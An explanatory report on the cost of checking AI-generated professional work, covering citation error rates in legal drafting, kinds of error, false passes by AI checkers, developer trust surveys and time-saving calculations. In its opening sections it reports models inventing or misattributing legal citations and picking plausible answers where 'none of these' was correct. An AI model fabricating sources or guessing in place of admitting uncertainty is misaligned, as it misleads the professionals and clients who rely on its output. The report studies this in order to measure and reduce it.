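# Verifying AI output in professional work: what checking costs, how to make it cheaper, and who answers for the result

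## What checking AI-assisted work involves

Verifying AI output means finding out whether it is correct and fit for its purpose. Lawyers, developers, doctors, accountants and researchers can now get a draft in minutes from a large language model, a system trained to continue text. The draft may contain mistakes, and the person who uses it has to look for them. The time, money and expertise that go into checking a piece of output are its verification cost, which the user bears even if the output has no mistakes.

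Suppose a lawyer receives an AI-drafted brief, the written argument that one side files with a court. It cites 40 earlier cases, and the lawyer must decide what to check before filing it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in them. With GPT-5.1, the newest model, 6.57% of citations pointed to a case that did not exist or carried the name of a different one. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would contain two or three bad ones on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%. The best model in the experiment, a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, had a rate of 1.23%, which still gives a 39% chance on the same assumption. Errors probably cluster in particular drafts, so the true chances per brief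 are likely somewhat lower. But the count leaves out real cases cited for things they do not say.

### Why sound drafts need checking too

The two or three bad citations will look like the other 37. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such filings, explained why in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily produce new ones. Since no lawyer knows every past case, the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

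In finance, similarly, *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) points out that a figure in generated text is a string of predicted tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds its output) and need not be the result of any calculation. Where evidence is missing, models tend to fill the gap with plausible content, partly because of how developers train and grade them: on most tests, a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits it is unsure. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this tendency with multiple-choice questions about what a court had held in a cited case. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the right answer with a similar holding from another case and made "none of these" the correct choice. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly low-cost models running with little reasoning, so the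 results are better evidence of the tendency than of how the best legal tools perform.

According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became less able to recognise errors as AI answers grew more plausible and fluent. A clumsy draft used to be a warning sign. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that producing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise and labour, which kept out a good deal of bad work. Plausible text now takes almost no effort to produce, so its plausibility is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

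So the lawyer has to check good drafts as well as bad ones, because only checking will show which is which. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) quantifies this for six kinds of document work in financial services. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, a reviewer who wanted to keep errors under 1% had to inspect all of its output, having no basis for skipping any. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share that needed inspection to 49%, although errors then exceeded 1% in 3 of 20 configurations. These figures come from one independent researcher's modest sample, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

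The lawyer also learns little from checking a few citations. If three of the 40 are bad and the lawyer checks five at random, all five will be fine about two times in three. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model the general case in *More Claims, Less Evidence* and find that, for a fixed number of checks, a clean result is weaker evidence the longer the document is, and especially weak when errors are sparse.

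### Types of error

The best-known fault is fabrication, in which the AI invents a case, quotation or study. A reader cannot detect this from the text alone, but a search will usually show whether the item is real.

Wrong facts are harder to catch, because the search finds a real case that does not say what the brief claims. This may well be the more common problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations by 15 models and found that 45.2% pointed to a real legal provision that did not support the claim, while only 1.6% pointed to one that did not exist. The models varied widely (GPT-5.4 cited correctly 90.3% of the time, the weakest model 23.1%), and Colombian law may be harder for them than American law. But American filings also contain both kinds of error. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case known for its invented authorities, Charlotin's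 *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabrications and seven misrepresentations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces a filing whose error falls between the two types. It gives the correct reference for a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributes to it a sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion.

Readers can check for faulty reasoning by examining the step from the premises to the conclusion, since both are on the page, but they may still miss the fault. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and found both obvious and subtle errors. In a question about owning dogs or cats, the feedback brought in birds and fish, which any student would notice. Elsewhere it treated two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, as interchangeable and didn't mention that Spearman's also works for ranked data,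 which a student still learning the difference could not catch.

A draft can also leave out something it needs, such as a relevant fact or a controlling authority (a decision that binds the court). Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls these errors of omission and distinguishes them from errors of commission, which are in the text and can be checked against the record. Rereading the 40 citations won't reveal a forty-first that should have been there. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That seems slightly too strong, because an experienced litigator will notice when a leading case is absent, and searching for contrary authority takes less work than writing a new brief. But either way, the lawyer relies on knowledge from outside the draft.

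Finally, a draft can be accurate and well argued but still answer the wrong question. Suppose the other side has moved for summary judgment, where the court asks whether the evidence leaves anything for a trial to decide, and the brief argues instead that the complaint states a valid claim. Someone who reads only the brief may miss the mistake, but a lawyer who rereads the motion before checking the citations can find it in a minute.

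### When checking is cheaper than producing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Solving x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 takes some work, but anyone can substitute x = 3 and see that the result is zero. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the extreme example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

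In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compared how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and he says checking someone else's data-processing program is about as much work as writing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that anyone could propose in a sentence would take years to test.

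*VEX-Bench* (2026) measured costs at that expensive end, using misinformation articles written and checked by machine. The cheapest models generated an article for about 0.1 cents, and an AI agent then spent more than 20 cents checking it. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of checking costs across the benchmark. Misinformation is an unfavourable case, and a professional's draft should contain far more that is true, but someone still has to look up its claims.

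A quick check often establishes something narrower than what the user needs to know. Wei says that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. That example is somewhat doubtful. A layperson can verify that pages load, but checking whether the site leaks private messages takes much more work. Similarly, substituting x = 3 into the equation proves that 3 is a solution but doesn't show that 1 and 2 are solutions too. For the brief, confirming that a case exists is easy, but confirming that it supports the sentence requires reading it, and confirming that the brief relies on the right cases requires legal research.

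In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) use "vibe researching" to mean research in which AI agents do the literature search, coding and drafting while a person steers. They argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it, while people who write the script gain that understanding along the way. The effort of checking therefore grows with the depth of reasoning in the work as well as with its length. Judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method, and a lawyer can only call a legal strategy good after thinking through the alternatives. Feng and Liu's paper is a perspective article with no measurements of its own, so their comparison of effort is an informed estimate and will vary with the reviewer.

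How well a user can check AI output depends largely on whether there is a ground truth, a record or fact independent of the AI system to compare it with. A lawyer can check a quotation against the published opinion but has nothing comparable for a litigation strategy, at least until the court rules. Even a win doesn't show that the strategy was the best available.

People can also make checking faster by preparing ground truth in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a good set of test cases for a program. Ma proposes something comparable for research papers, which is to have authors record once, in a structured form, which evidence supports which claim, so that each reader doesn't have to work it out from the prose. A lawyer could do this on a small scale by asking for the supporting passage from each case to be copied next to the sentence that relies on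 it, but would still have to check that the passage is real.

### Kinds of check

In ascending order of usual cost:

1. Automatic test. A program applies a fixed rule without anyone reading the draft. It can look up all 40 citations in a database, add the columns of a spreadsheet or run tests on code. Each run is nearly free, although somebody had to write the rule or build the database first.
2. Comparison with a source. Someone opens the cited case at the cited page and reads whether it supports the claim. The cost rises with the number of claims and with the price of access: page numbers for many American cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial services, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers can charge up to $100 a query.
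3. Review by the user. The lawyer reads the whole draft for its argument and for whether it answers the motion.
4. Second reader. Another person or system examines the work after someone has produced or checked it. A colleague has to reconstruct the argument from nothing, and that cost recurs with every new reader. An AI reader is much cheaper and may belong near the top of this list.
5. Redoing the work. Another lawyer researches the question without seeing the draft, and the two compare results. This costs about as much as doing without AI in the first place, and it is the most dependable way to find omissions.

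This order doesn't always hold, since redoing a short calculation can be quicker than reviewing it. A low total cost can also be misleading. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "verification tax" for software, which is the combined cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework, divided by the cost of generating the code. It warns that the figure can be low simply because a team skipped its tests or approved changes with little review.

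### False passes and false alarms

Checks also make mistakes. A false pass is a faulty output that a check accepts, and a false alarm is a sound output that it rejects. The residual error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are still faulty.

Verma's experiment gives realistic values for the first two. He took genuine citations from court opinions, changed only the page number in some of them, and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited page supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the altered citations and wrongly rejected 4.1% of the genuine ones. GPT-4o, an older model, caught 60.6% and wrongly rejected 34.9%.

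Suppose four of the lawyer's 40 citations give the wrong page, and the lawyer looks up and corrects whatever the checker flags. With Opus 4.6, the lawyer does about three lookups, half of them needless, and about 6% of the citations in the filed brief are still wrong, or two to three citations. With GPT-4o, the lawyer does about 15 lookups, 12 or 13 of them needless, and about 4% are still wrong.

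Which system is better depends on how much harm a false pass does. Demir suggests scoring such systems by multiplying the number of wrong citations by a weight, k, and adding the number of needless reviews. On the figures above, GPT-4o is better if one wrong citation in a filing does more harm than 11 or 12 needless lookups. Courts now fine lawyers for such errors, so many lawyers would probably accept the extra lookups, but Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research.

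All of this assumes that the ground truth is right. In Ahuja's study, one answer key wrongly recorded a client as meeting size thresholds when the client's figures fell below them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. Every automated check passed throughout, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

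## How far professionals trust AI output, and how often they check it

The lawyer with 40 citations can find the bad ones only by checking, and people are less likely to check output they already believe. Most surveys on this subject measure trust, which is what people say they believe about AI output. Reliance is what they do with it, including using it unchecked. A developer who says in a survey that she distrusts AI code may still approve it without reading it.

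Much of the evidence on how trust has changed comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that has included AI in its annual survey since 2023. People often cite the survey as evidence that trust has fallen as use has risen. That appears to be true up to 2025, although the fall was probably smaller than the published figures imply. Stack Overflow changed the question in 2026, so it is hard to tell what has happened since.

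### Stack Overflow's surveys from 2023 to 2025

In its 2024 and 2025 Developer Surveys, Stack Overflow asked respondents how much they "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow. The five answers ranged from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with a neutral midpoint. Erin Yepis, the company's senior analyst, said in The Stack Overflow Podcast's *Diving into the results of the 2025 Developer Survey* (2025) that the question had stayed the same since 2023.

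Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools. Among those who used them or planned to, 3% highly trusted their accuracy and 39% somewhat trusted it. Wright's *Developers* (2023) adds that 27% distrusted it and 31% were undecided. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) shows that use had risen by 18 points while trust had hardly changed. Trust changed sharply in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

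| Year | All responses | Who answered the trust question | Used AI tools | Trusted accuracy | Distrusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 90,000 | people who used AI or planned to | 44% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | over 65,000 | 37,302 people, apparently current users only | 61.8% | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| 2025 | 49,009 | 33,244 people, including most non-users | 78.5% | 32.7% | 45.7% |

The totals for the first two years come from TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* and from *New data from Stack Overflow shows widening gap* (2024) by Prosus, which owns Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), reports that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. The 31% is probably the 2024 figure, calculated by rounding up its two parts before adding them.

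None of these samples is random. Stack Overflow (2025) recruited people mainly through messages on its own site, blog posts, emails, banner adverts and social media, and it acknowledges that its most engaged users were more likely to notice the invitations. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) was an open invitation that asked readers to pass it on. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, which could tilt the results towards people who like AI less. Stack Overflow also sells human-verified answers as a remedy for unreliable AI, so it has some commercial interest in low trust. This is no reason to doubt its tables, but they are a safer source than its headlines.

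Published figures for trust in AI output differ even for a single year. For 2025, the survey page gives 33%, Yepis gave 32% on the podcast, and Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40%. The 33% combines the 3.1% who highly trusted AI output with the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it, and Yepis's 32% is probably the same sum rounded down. The 29% seems to count only people who somewhat trusted it. Stack Overflow doesn't say so, but that group fell from 40.3% in 2024 to 29.6% in 2025, which matches its figures if both are rounded down. Its chief executive appears to use the same pair in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, where he puts trust at about 30%, down from about 40%. The better comparison is 43% to 33%, which The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reported.

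### How much of the fall is real

Even that comparison has a problem, because Stack Overflow asked different groups each year. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question and about 37,600 said they currently used AI tools, so it seems only users saw it. In 2025, 33,244 of the 33,662 people who answered the question on use also answered this one, so nearly everyone must have seen it, including most of the 21.5% who did not use AI. People who avoid a tool are presumably more likely to distrust it, so including them would raise reported distrust even if no user had changed their mind.

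If, to take the extreme case, every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI output, distrust among users would be (45.7 − 21.5) / 78.5, or 31%, almost exactly the 2024 figure. Trust among users would be 32.7 / 78.5, or 42%, compared with 43% in 2024. Nearly all of the apparent change would then come from the change in who answered.

The true effect must be smaller, since some non-users will have picked the neutral answer or even said they trusted AI. If two-thirds of non-users distrusted it, distrust among users would be about 40%, a rise of ten points instead of 15. Stack Overflow publishes professional developers' results separately, and the change among them is also small in the limiting case. If every professional who didn't use AI distrusted it, distrust among those who did would be 33%, up from 31%, and trust would be 40%, down from 42%.

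The same problem affects the figures on how favourably developers view AI tools. Stack Overflow reports a drop from 72% favourable in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and suggests that many people have been disappointed. But the number of answers in 2024 matches the number of people who used AI or planned to, so the question probably went only to them. In 2025 it also went to the 16.2% who had no plans to use AI. If none of them were favourable, the 2025 share among everyone else would be 71%. It seems quite likely that most of the drop comes from including them.

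A smaller survey gives some reason to think that distrust among users did grow. In the Solidity Developer Survey 2025, with 1,095 respondents, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output. Even if everyone in the other 12% was distrustful, at least 37% of the regular users were too, compared with 30% among Stack Overflow's users in 2024. But Solidity is a programming language for blockchain programs, which often control money directly, so bugs can be very expensive and its developers may be warier than most.

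These figures suggest that distrust among developers who use AI rose between 2024 and 2025, probably by several percentage points but less than 15.

### Why trust might have fallen

The most popular explanation is experience. Ryan Donovan, who hosts the podcast, suggested that people trust AI less the more they use it, because they learn its limits, and Yepis called this a good hypothesis. The 2025 survey offers some support. 66% of respondents had met AI solutions that were almost right, 45% said that debugging AI code took more time, and only 4% had encountered no problems. (The company's blog post swaps the first two figures.)

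However, Stack Overflow first asked about these frustrations in 2025, so the survey can't show whether they had become more common. Use also rose from 44% to 62% between 2023 and 2024 without any loss of trust. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users viewed AI at least somewhat favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. If familiarity mostly bred distrust, one would expect daily users to view AI less favourably than others, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people who like a tool will use it more often.

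Perhaps developers have moved on to harder tasks. Someone who used AI to write short functions in 2024 and asked it to restructure a whole program in 2025 could see more failures even if the model had improved. Stack Overflow didn't ask how hard people's tasks were, but it did ask how well AI handled complex ones. In 2024, 36% rated it good or very good and 43% bad or very poor. The 2025 survey added an answer for people who didn't use AI on complex tasks or didn't know. Among the rest, 36% again rated it good or very good, and 48% bad or very poor. So opinions of AI on complex tasks got slightly worse, which fits this explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

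Another possible explanation is that newer users were more reluctant. If early users were enthusiasts and later ones used AI because their managers told them to, average trust would fall without anyone becoming less trusting. People who had started since the previous survey would make up about a fifth of users in 2025. If 24% of them trusted AI output and everyone else stayed at 43%, the average would fall to 39%. That seems plausible, but to test it, Stack Overflow would have to ask people when they started using AI.

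The mix of countries also affects the overall level of trust, but it can't explain much of the fall. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with only 22% in Germany. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) puts India's share of respondents at 7.2%. For a change in India's share alone to account for the fall, Indian developers would have had to make up nearly half of the 2024 sample.

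Stack Overflow's 2024 table already has a neutral answer, chosen by 26.6% of all respondents. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) therefore looks mistaken when it says that a neutral option was introduced in 2025 and attributes to it part of a reported fall in trust among people learning to code, from 49.1% to 37.4%. The published 2025 table omits the neutral answer, and the other four add up to only 78.4%, which may have caused the confusion.

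### The 2026 survey

In October 2026 the company published a new set of results from 30,903 respondents. It now asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents", without mentioning accuracy, and it replaced all the answers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these results for the 14,304 people who responded:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 6,872 | 48.0% |
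| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow sums this up as more than 87% having some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% combines every answer that begins "I trust it", each of which limits that trust in some way. The source of the 31% is unclear. Stack Overflow's 2025 figure for all respondents was 33%. Trust was 31% in some smaller groups that year, such as developers with more than ten years' experience, and 31% was also the published figure for *distrust* in 2024.

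Whatever its source, last year's figure is based on a different question. A developer who reads every line that AI writes might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same developer could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and be counted in the 87%, without any change in opinion or habits. That answer hardly describes trust in the ordinary sense, since someone who has verified the output no longer needs to trust it.

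The share of people who trust AI output depends on which of these answers count as trust. Only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. Adding those who trust it for many other tasks gives 23%, and adding everyone else who expressed some trust gives 87%. Different wording had also produced a large gap in 2024, when DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, found that 24% of its respondents trusted AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal", while Stack Overflow's figure was 43%.

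The question on favourability changed less, and the total who were favourable rose slightly, from 60% to 62%. The very favourable share rose from 23% to 32%, and the unfavourable share from 20% to 22%. Opinion may still have fallen, because so few people picked the answer for non-users on the trust question that the 2026 section on AI may have gone mainly to users. If it did, the right comparison is with users in 2025, who were probably well above 60% favourable. The full data, which Stack Overflow plans to release, should help to settle this.

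Use has also become harder to compare across years. Our World in Data notes that the 2026 survey asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", instead of in the development process, and had respondents tick the kinds they used. Even so, use has probably grown. In a smaller Stack Overflow poll in April 2026, 59% of respondents used AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, compared with 31% in the 2025 survey.

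### How often people check

The survey doesn't show whether developers who trust output that is easy to verify check it every time, or skip the check because they know they could do it. Under the heading of how people verify AI answers, it also reports that 93% consider source citations at least somewhat important, but people can value citations without opening them.

Some evidence concerns how people check AI output. Of the developers in the 2026 survey, 16% said they visited Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before. That covers only one website, and most checking of code happens elsewhere, for example by running it. DORA's *Survey Questions* includes a more direct question about how much effort people put into "critically evaluating an AI's response for accuracy". Effort is closer to behaviour than trust is, although respondents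 may overstate it.

Unchecked use is common outside software. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI. In the 17 countries the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it even as they used it more.

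If the same people had answered both questions, at least 20% of them would have been unwilling to trust AI and would have used its output unchecked anyway. The real overlap is uncertain because the trust figure covers the general public and the reliance figure covers employees. The 66% figure also doesn't measure how often people skipped the check or what was at stake. It could include someone who only left a suggested email subject line unchecked, which is sensible, as well as someone who never checked a contract. Even so, the survey is good reason not to treat low trust as evidence of careful checking.

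People could behave this way for ordinary reasons. Someone with ten minutes before a deadline may doubt a draft and send it anyway. Others may intend to check but stop looking because the output came from a machine. This tendency is called automation bias, and experiments can measure it better than surveys can.

Developers are also an unusual group to generalise from. They can run a program to see whether it works, so the condition "when I can easily verify it" covers much of their work. A lawyer can easily check whether a case exists but not whether an argument is good, and an accountant can trace a figure to a ledger more easily than confirm that a judgement about a doubtful debt is reasonable. If lawyers and accountants followed the developers' rule, they would trust AI with a smaller share of their work than developers do, but the developer surveys can't show whether they follow it.

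### Whether lower trust is a problem

Whether a fall in trust is good or bad depends on how reliable the output is. Trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability.

Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 routine functions right, but only 60 of 100 changes to an old, complicated program. A developer who accepts everything ends up with 45 faults. After some bad experiences, she starts checking every change to the old program but still accepts the routine functions unchecked. If she catches every fault in those changes, five faults remain. She trusts AI less than before, but her trust is better calibrated to how reliable it is on each kind of task.

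If she then becomes suspicious of the routine functions as well, she will check 95 sound ones to find five faulty ones. That is worthwhile for software that controls a pacemaker, but probably a waste of time for software that arranges her holiday photos. A survey of her trust in AI would show a decline at both steps, although only the first was clearly an improvement.

The fall in trust in 2025 could be a correction of earlier overconfidence or an overreaction. To tell which, we would need data on trust and accuracy for the same pieces of output, and Stack Overflow doesn't collect data on accuracy. Models were improving over this period, which on its own should have raised well-calibrated trust. Lower trust was the right response only if developers trusted AI too much in 2024 or had started giving it harder work.

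There is better evidence that developers distinguish between tasks. In 2025, 76% of developers had no plans to use AI to deploy and monitor software, where a mistake can reach customers immediately, while 29% had no plans to use it to write code. In 2026, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This division of labour seems reasonable, because a developer who knows the area can spot a wrong answer faster and a fault in unreleased code takes less work to fix.

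It also means that someone can sensibly use AI a great deal while trusting it very little, provided that checking takes little effort and they actually do it. The Melbourne and KPMG figures are worrying because they show people doubting the output but using it unchecked. Even if those people doubt it exactly as much as they should, its errors still get through.

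## Working out whether AI still saves time after checking

Carefully checking AI drafts can take more time than the drafts save. Whether it does depends on how long the work takes by hand, how long a draft takes to check, and how often drafts are usable.

### The break-even point

Suppose a lawyer has to write a memo that takes 240 minutes by hand. Call this time H. Getting a draft from an AI system takes G = 5 minutes, and reviewing it takes R = 60. The draft is acceptable with probability w. If it isn't, the lawyer throws it away and writes the memo by hand after all. The expected time with AI is therefore G + R + (1 − w)H, and AI saves time if

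G + R + (1 − w)H < H

This simplifies to w > (G + R) / H. Here the right-hand side is 65/240, so AI saves time on average if more than 27% of drafts are acceptable. If half are acceptable, the lawyer spends 185 minutes on average and saves 55. If only a fifth are, the average is 257 minutes, which is longer than working without AI.

If review took 15 minutes, say because automatic tests covered most of it, the threshold would be 20/240, or 8%. If it took 200 minutes, the threshold would be 85%. A mediocre system can therefore save time on work that is quick to check, and a much better one can still waste time if checking is slow.

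The formula assumes that bad drafts take as long to review as good ones, but a lawyer may see within ten minutes that a draft answers the wrong question. If each bad draft took ten minutes to reject and each good one still took 60 to approve, the threshold would fall from 27% to 8%, the same as if every review took 15 minutes. It therefore makes sense to start with the check most likely to rule out a bad draft quickly.

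Assuming that the lawyer throws away every bad draft is also pessimistic. If the lawyer could always repair a bad draft in 90 minutes, the total would never exceed 155 minutes, and AI would save time even if every draft needed repair. Repair is practical for a memo with a few wrong dates, but a memo built on the wrong legal theory may contain little worth keeping.

But G is often more than five minutes. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* reports that developers spend some of the time AI saves them on prompting as well as verification. One developer described spending less time writing code but more time "babysitting the AI". If the lawyer spends 40 minutes collecting documents and explaining the client's situation to the system, and wouldn't otherwise have needed to, those minutes belong in G.

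### Adding the cost of missed faults

Reviewers sometimes accept faulty drafts. To include this, let w be the probability that the lawyer accepts a draft, e the residual error rate among accepted drafts, and L the cost of one missed fault, converted into minutes of work. Memos written by hand have faults too, at some rate h, so only the difference between e and h matters. AI now pays if

wH − (G + R) > w(e − h)L

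The left side is the time saved and the right side is the extra expected loss from faults.

Suppose the lawyer accepts 60% of AI drafts, 3% of those are still faulty, and 1% of handwritten memos are. AI saves 79 minutes per memo before counting faults. If the memo is for a colleague and a fault would take two hours to fix, the extra expected loss from using AI is less than two minutes. But if the memo goes into a court filing, and a fault there would do as much damage as losing 300 hours of work, the extra expected loss is 216 minutes, and the lawyer would do better to write the memo by hand. With these error rates, writing by hand becomes the better choice once a fault does more damage than losing about 110 hours of work.

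More careful review may not make the AI draft worthwhile. If a second hour of review cut the residual error rate from 3% to 1.5%, the expected loss would fall to 54 minutes, but the time saved would fall to 19 minutes, so AI would still be the worse choice for the court filing.

High stakes can also favour AI. If the reviewed draft has fewer faults than the lawyer's own work, perhaps because the lawyer is tired or new to the subject, then e is less than h and the benefit grows with L. Few people know either rate for their own work. They can time a review, but to measure e they would have to recheck drafts they had already accepted for faults they missed.

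### OpenAI's measurements

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation with measured times. The OpenAI benchmark covers work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, and others in the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human deliverables.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the average time by hand was 404 minutes and the average review took 109. That makes R/H 27%, coincidentally the same as the threshold for the lawyer's memo. In money, the averages were $361 for doing the task and $86 for reviewing it. An appendix then calculates what happens if a professional tries the model, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

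| Model | Drafts rated better than the human's | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one try, then by hand | Speed-up with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

Once someone has to review GPT-5's work and redo what fails, the apparent speed-up falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold, so an average task takes about 360 minutes instead of 404. With GPT-4o, the professional would finish sooner without AI. All four models are now old, and newer ones probably produce work that passes review more often. But even if a model's work always passed, these tasks would be at most 3.7 times faster, because review alone takes 109 minutes, unless review itself got quicker.

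The 1.12 speed-up is probably too low in one respect, because w is defined strictly. A draft counts as a success only if a grader preferred it to an experienced professional's work, while most employers would accept something slightly worse. OpenAI had other experts rate GPT-5's losing drafts, and they judged only about 29% bad or catastrophic, which suggests that at most about 18% of all its drafts were unfit for use. Using 82% as w gives a speed-up of about 2.2.

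The last column seems too optimistic because it assumes that a model that has just failed a task is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on the first. Some tasks are harder for a model than others, and a failure is evidence that the task is one of them. In the extreme case where GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the rest, retries on the rest would go on forever. Another attempt is worth its review time only if the chance of success is still above roughly 28%. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues note that people improve their prompts after a failure and get faster at reviewing a familiar task.

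It is less clear whether the review time of 109 minutes is too high or too low. That is how long graders took to rank deliverables the first time they judged a given task. They had a human version to compare with, which a professional using AI normally would not, and they would not be held responsible for the work they ranked first. A professional about to sign the work might take longer, or might be quicker if they already knew the client and the files.

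The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out things like where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. In most jobs, somebody has to write those instructions, and the calculation doesn't include their time.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or just under 2% of all its drafts, as catastrophic. The category included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. If reviewers missed one in ten of these drafts, even the saving implied by the 2.2-fold speed-up would disappear once each missed mistake did as much harm as losing about 2,000 hours, or a year of someone's work. A wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than that, but a badly designed sales brochure probably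 couldn't.

### Will checking become the bottleneck?

If models keep improving and review doesn't get quicker, checking will take up more and more of the time that remains. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this idea. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying it is

wage × feedback time / experience

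Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, which might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting. More computing power makes automation cheaper, but it doesn't lower the cost of verification because it isn't part of the formula.

The model sorts tasks into four zones by comparing the cost of automation with a human's wage, and the cost of verification with the most anyone would pay for it. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify fall in the "safe industrial zone". If they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, they fall in the "runaway risk zone", where firms are tempted to use the output unchecked. Tasks in the other two zones are hard to automate, so people keep doing them whether or not anyone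 can verify them. More computing power brings more tasks into the first two zones, but it can't move a task from the runaway risk zone to the safe one.

Verification may become more expensive. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or by deliberate practice, and lose it at a steady rate. If AI took over 40% of the routine work and no other training replaced it, experience would eventually fall by 40%, and verification would cost 67% more at the same wage. A firm that uses AI instead of junior lawyers could have too few senior lawyers in ten years to check the AI's work.

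Catalini and colleagues' main result depends heavily on leaving computing power out of the cost of verification. But software that finds the relevant passage or monitors a system for faults makes checking faster, and it improves with AI. They accept that better tools can speed up feedback and make experts more effective. They worry more about using AI to check AI, because the two may miss the same errors. Checking would then seem to take less effort while more errors got through.

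Feedback time is also an imperfect measure of the effort of checking. A court may take a year to rule on a brief, but a lawyer can look up its citations in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by saying that whoever approved the work remains exposed to its faults until the outcome is known. That risk is real, but it is separate from the hours spent reviewing.

Someone could test the model by tracking, over several years, how much skilled time goes into checking comparable tasks and how many faults get through. If checking time fell as quickly as the cost of generation, with no rise in missed faults, the central claim would be wrong. Evidence that AI reviewers rarely make the same mistakes as the AI systems they check would also weaken the claim considerably.

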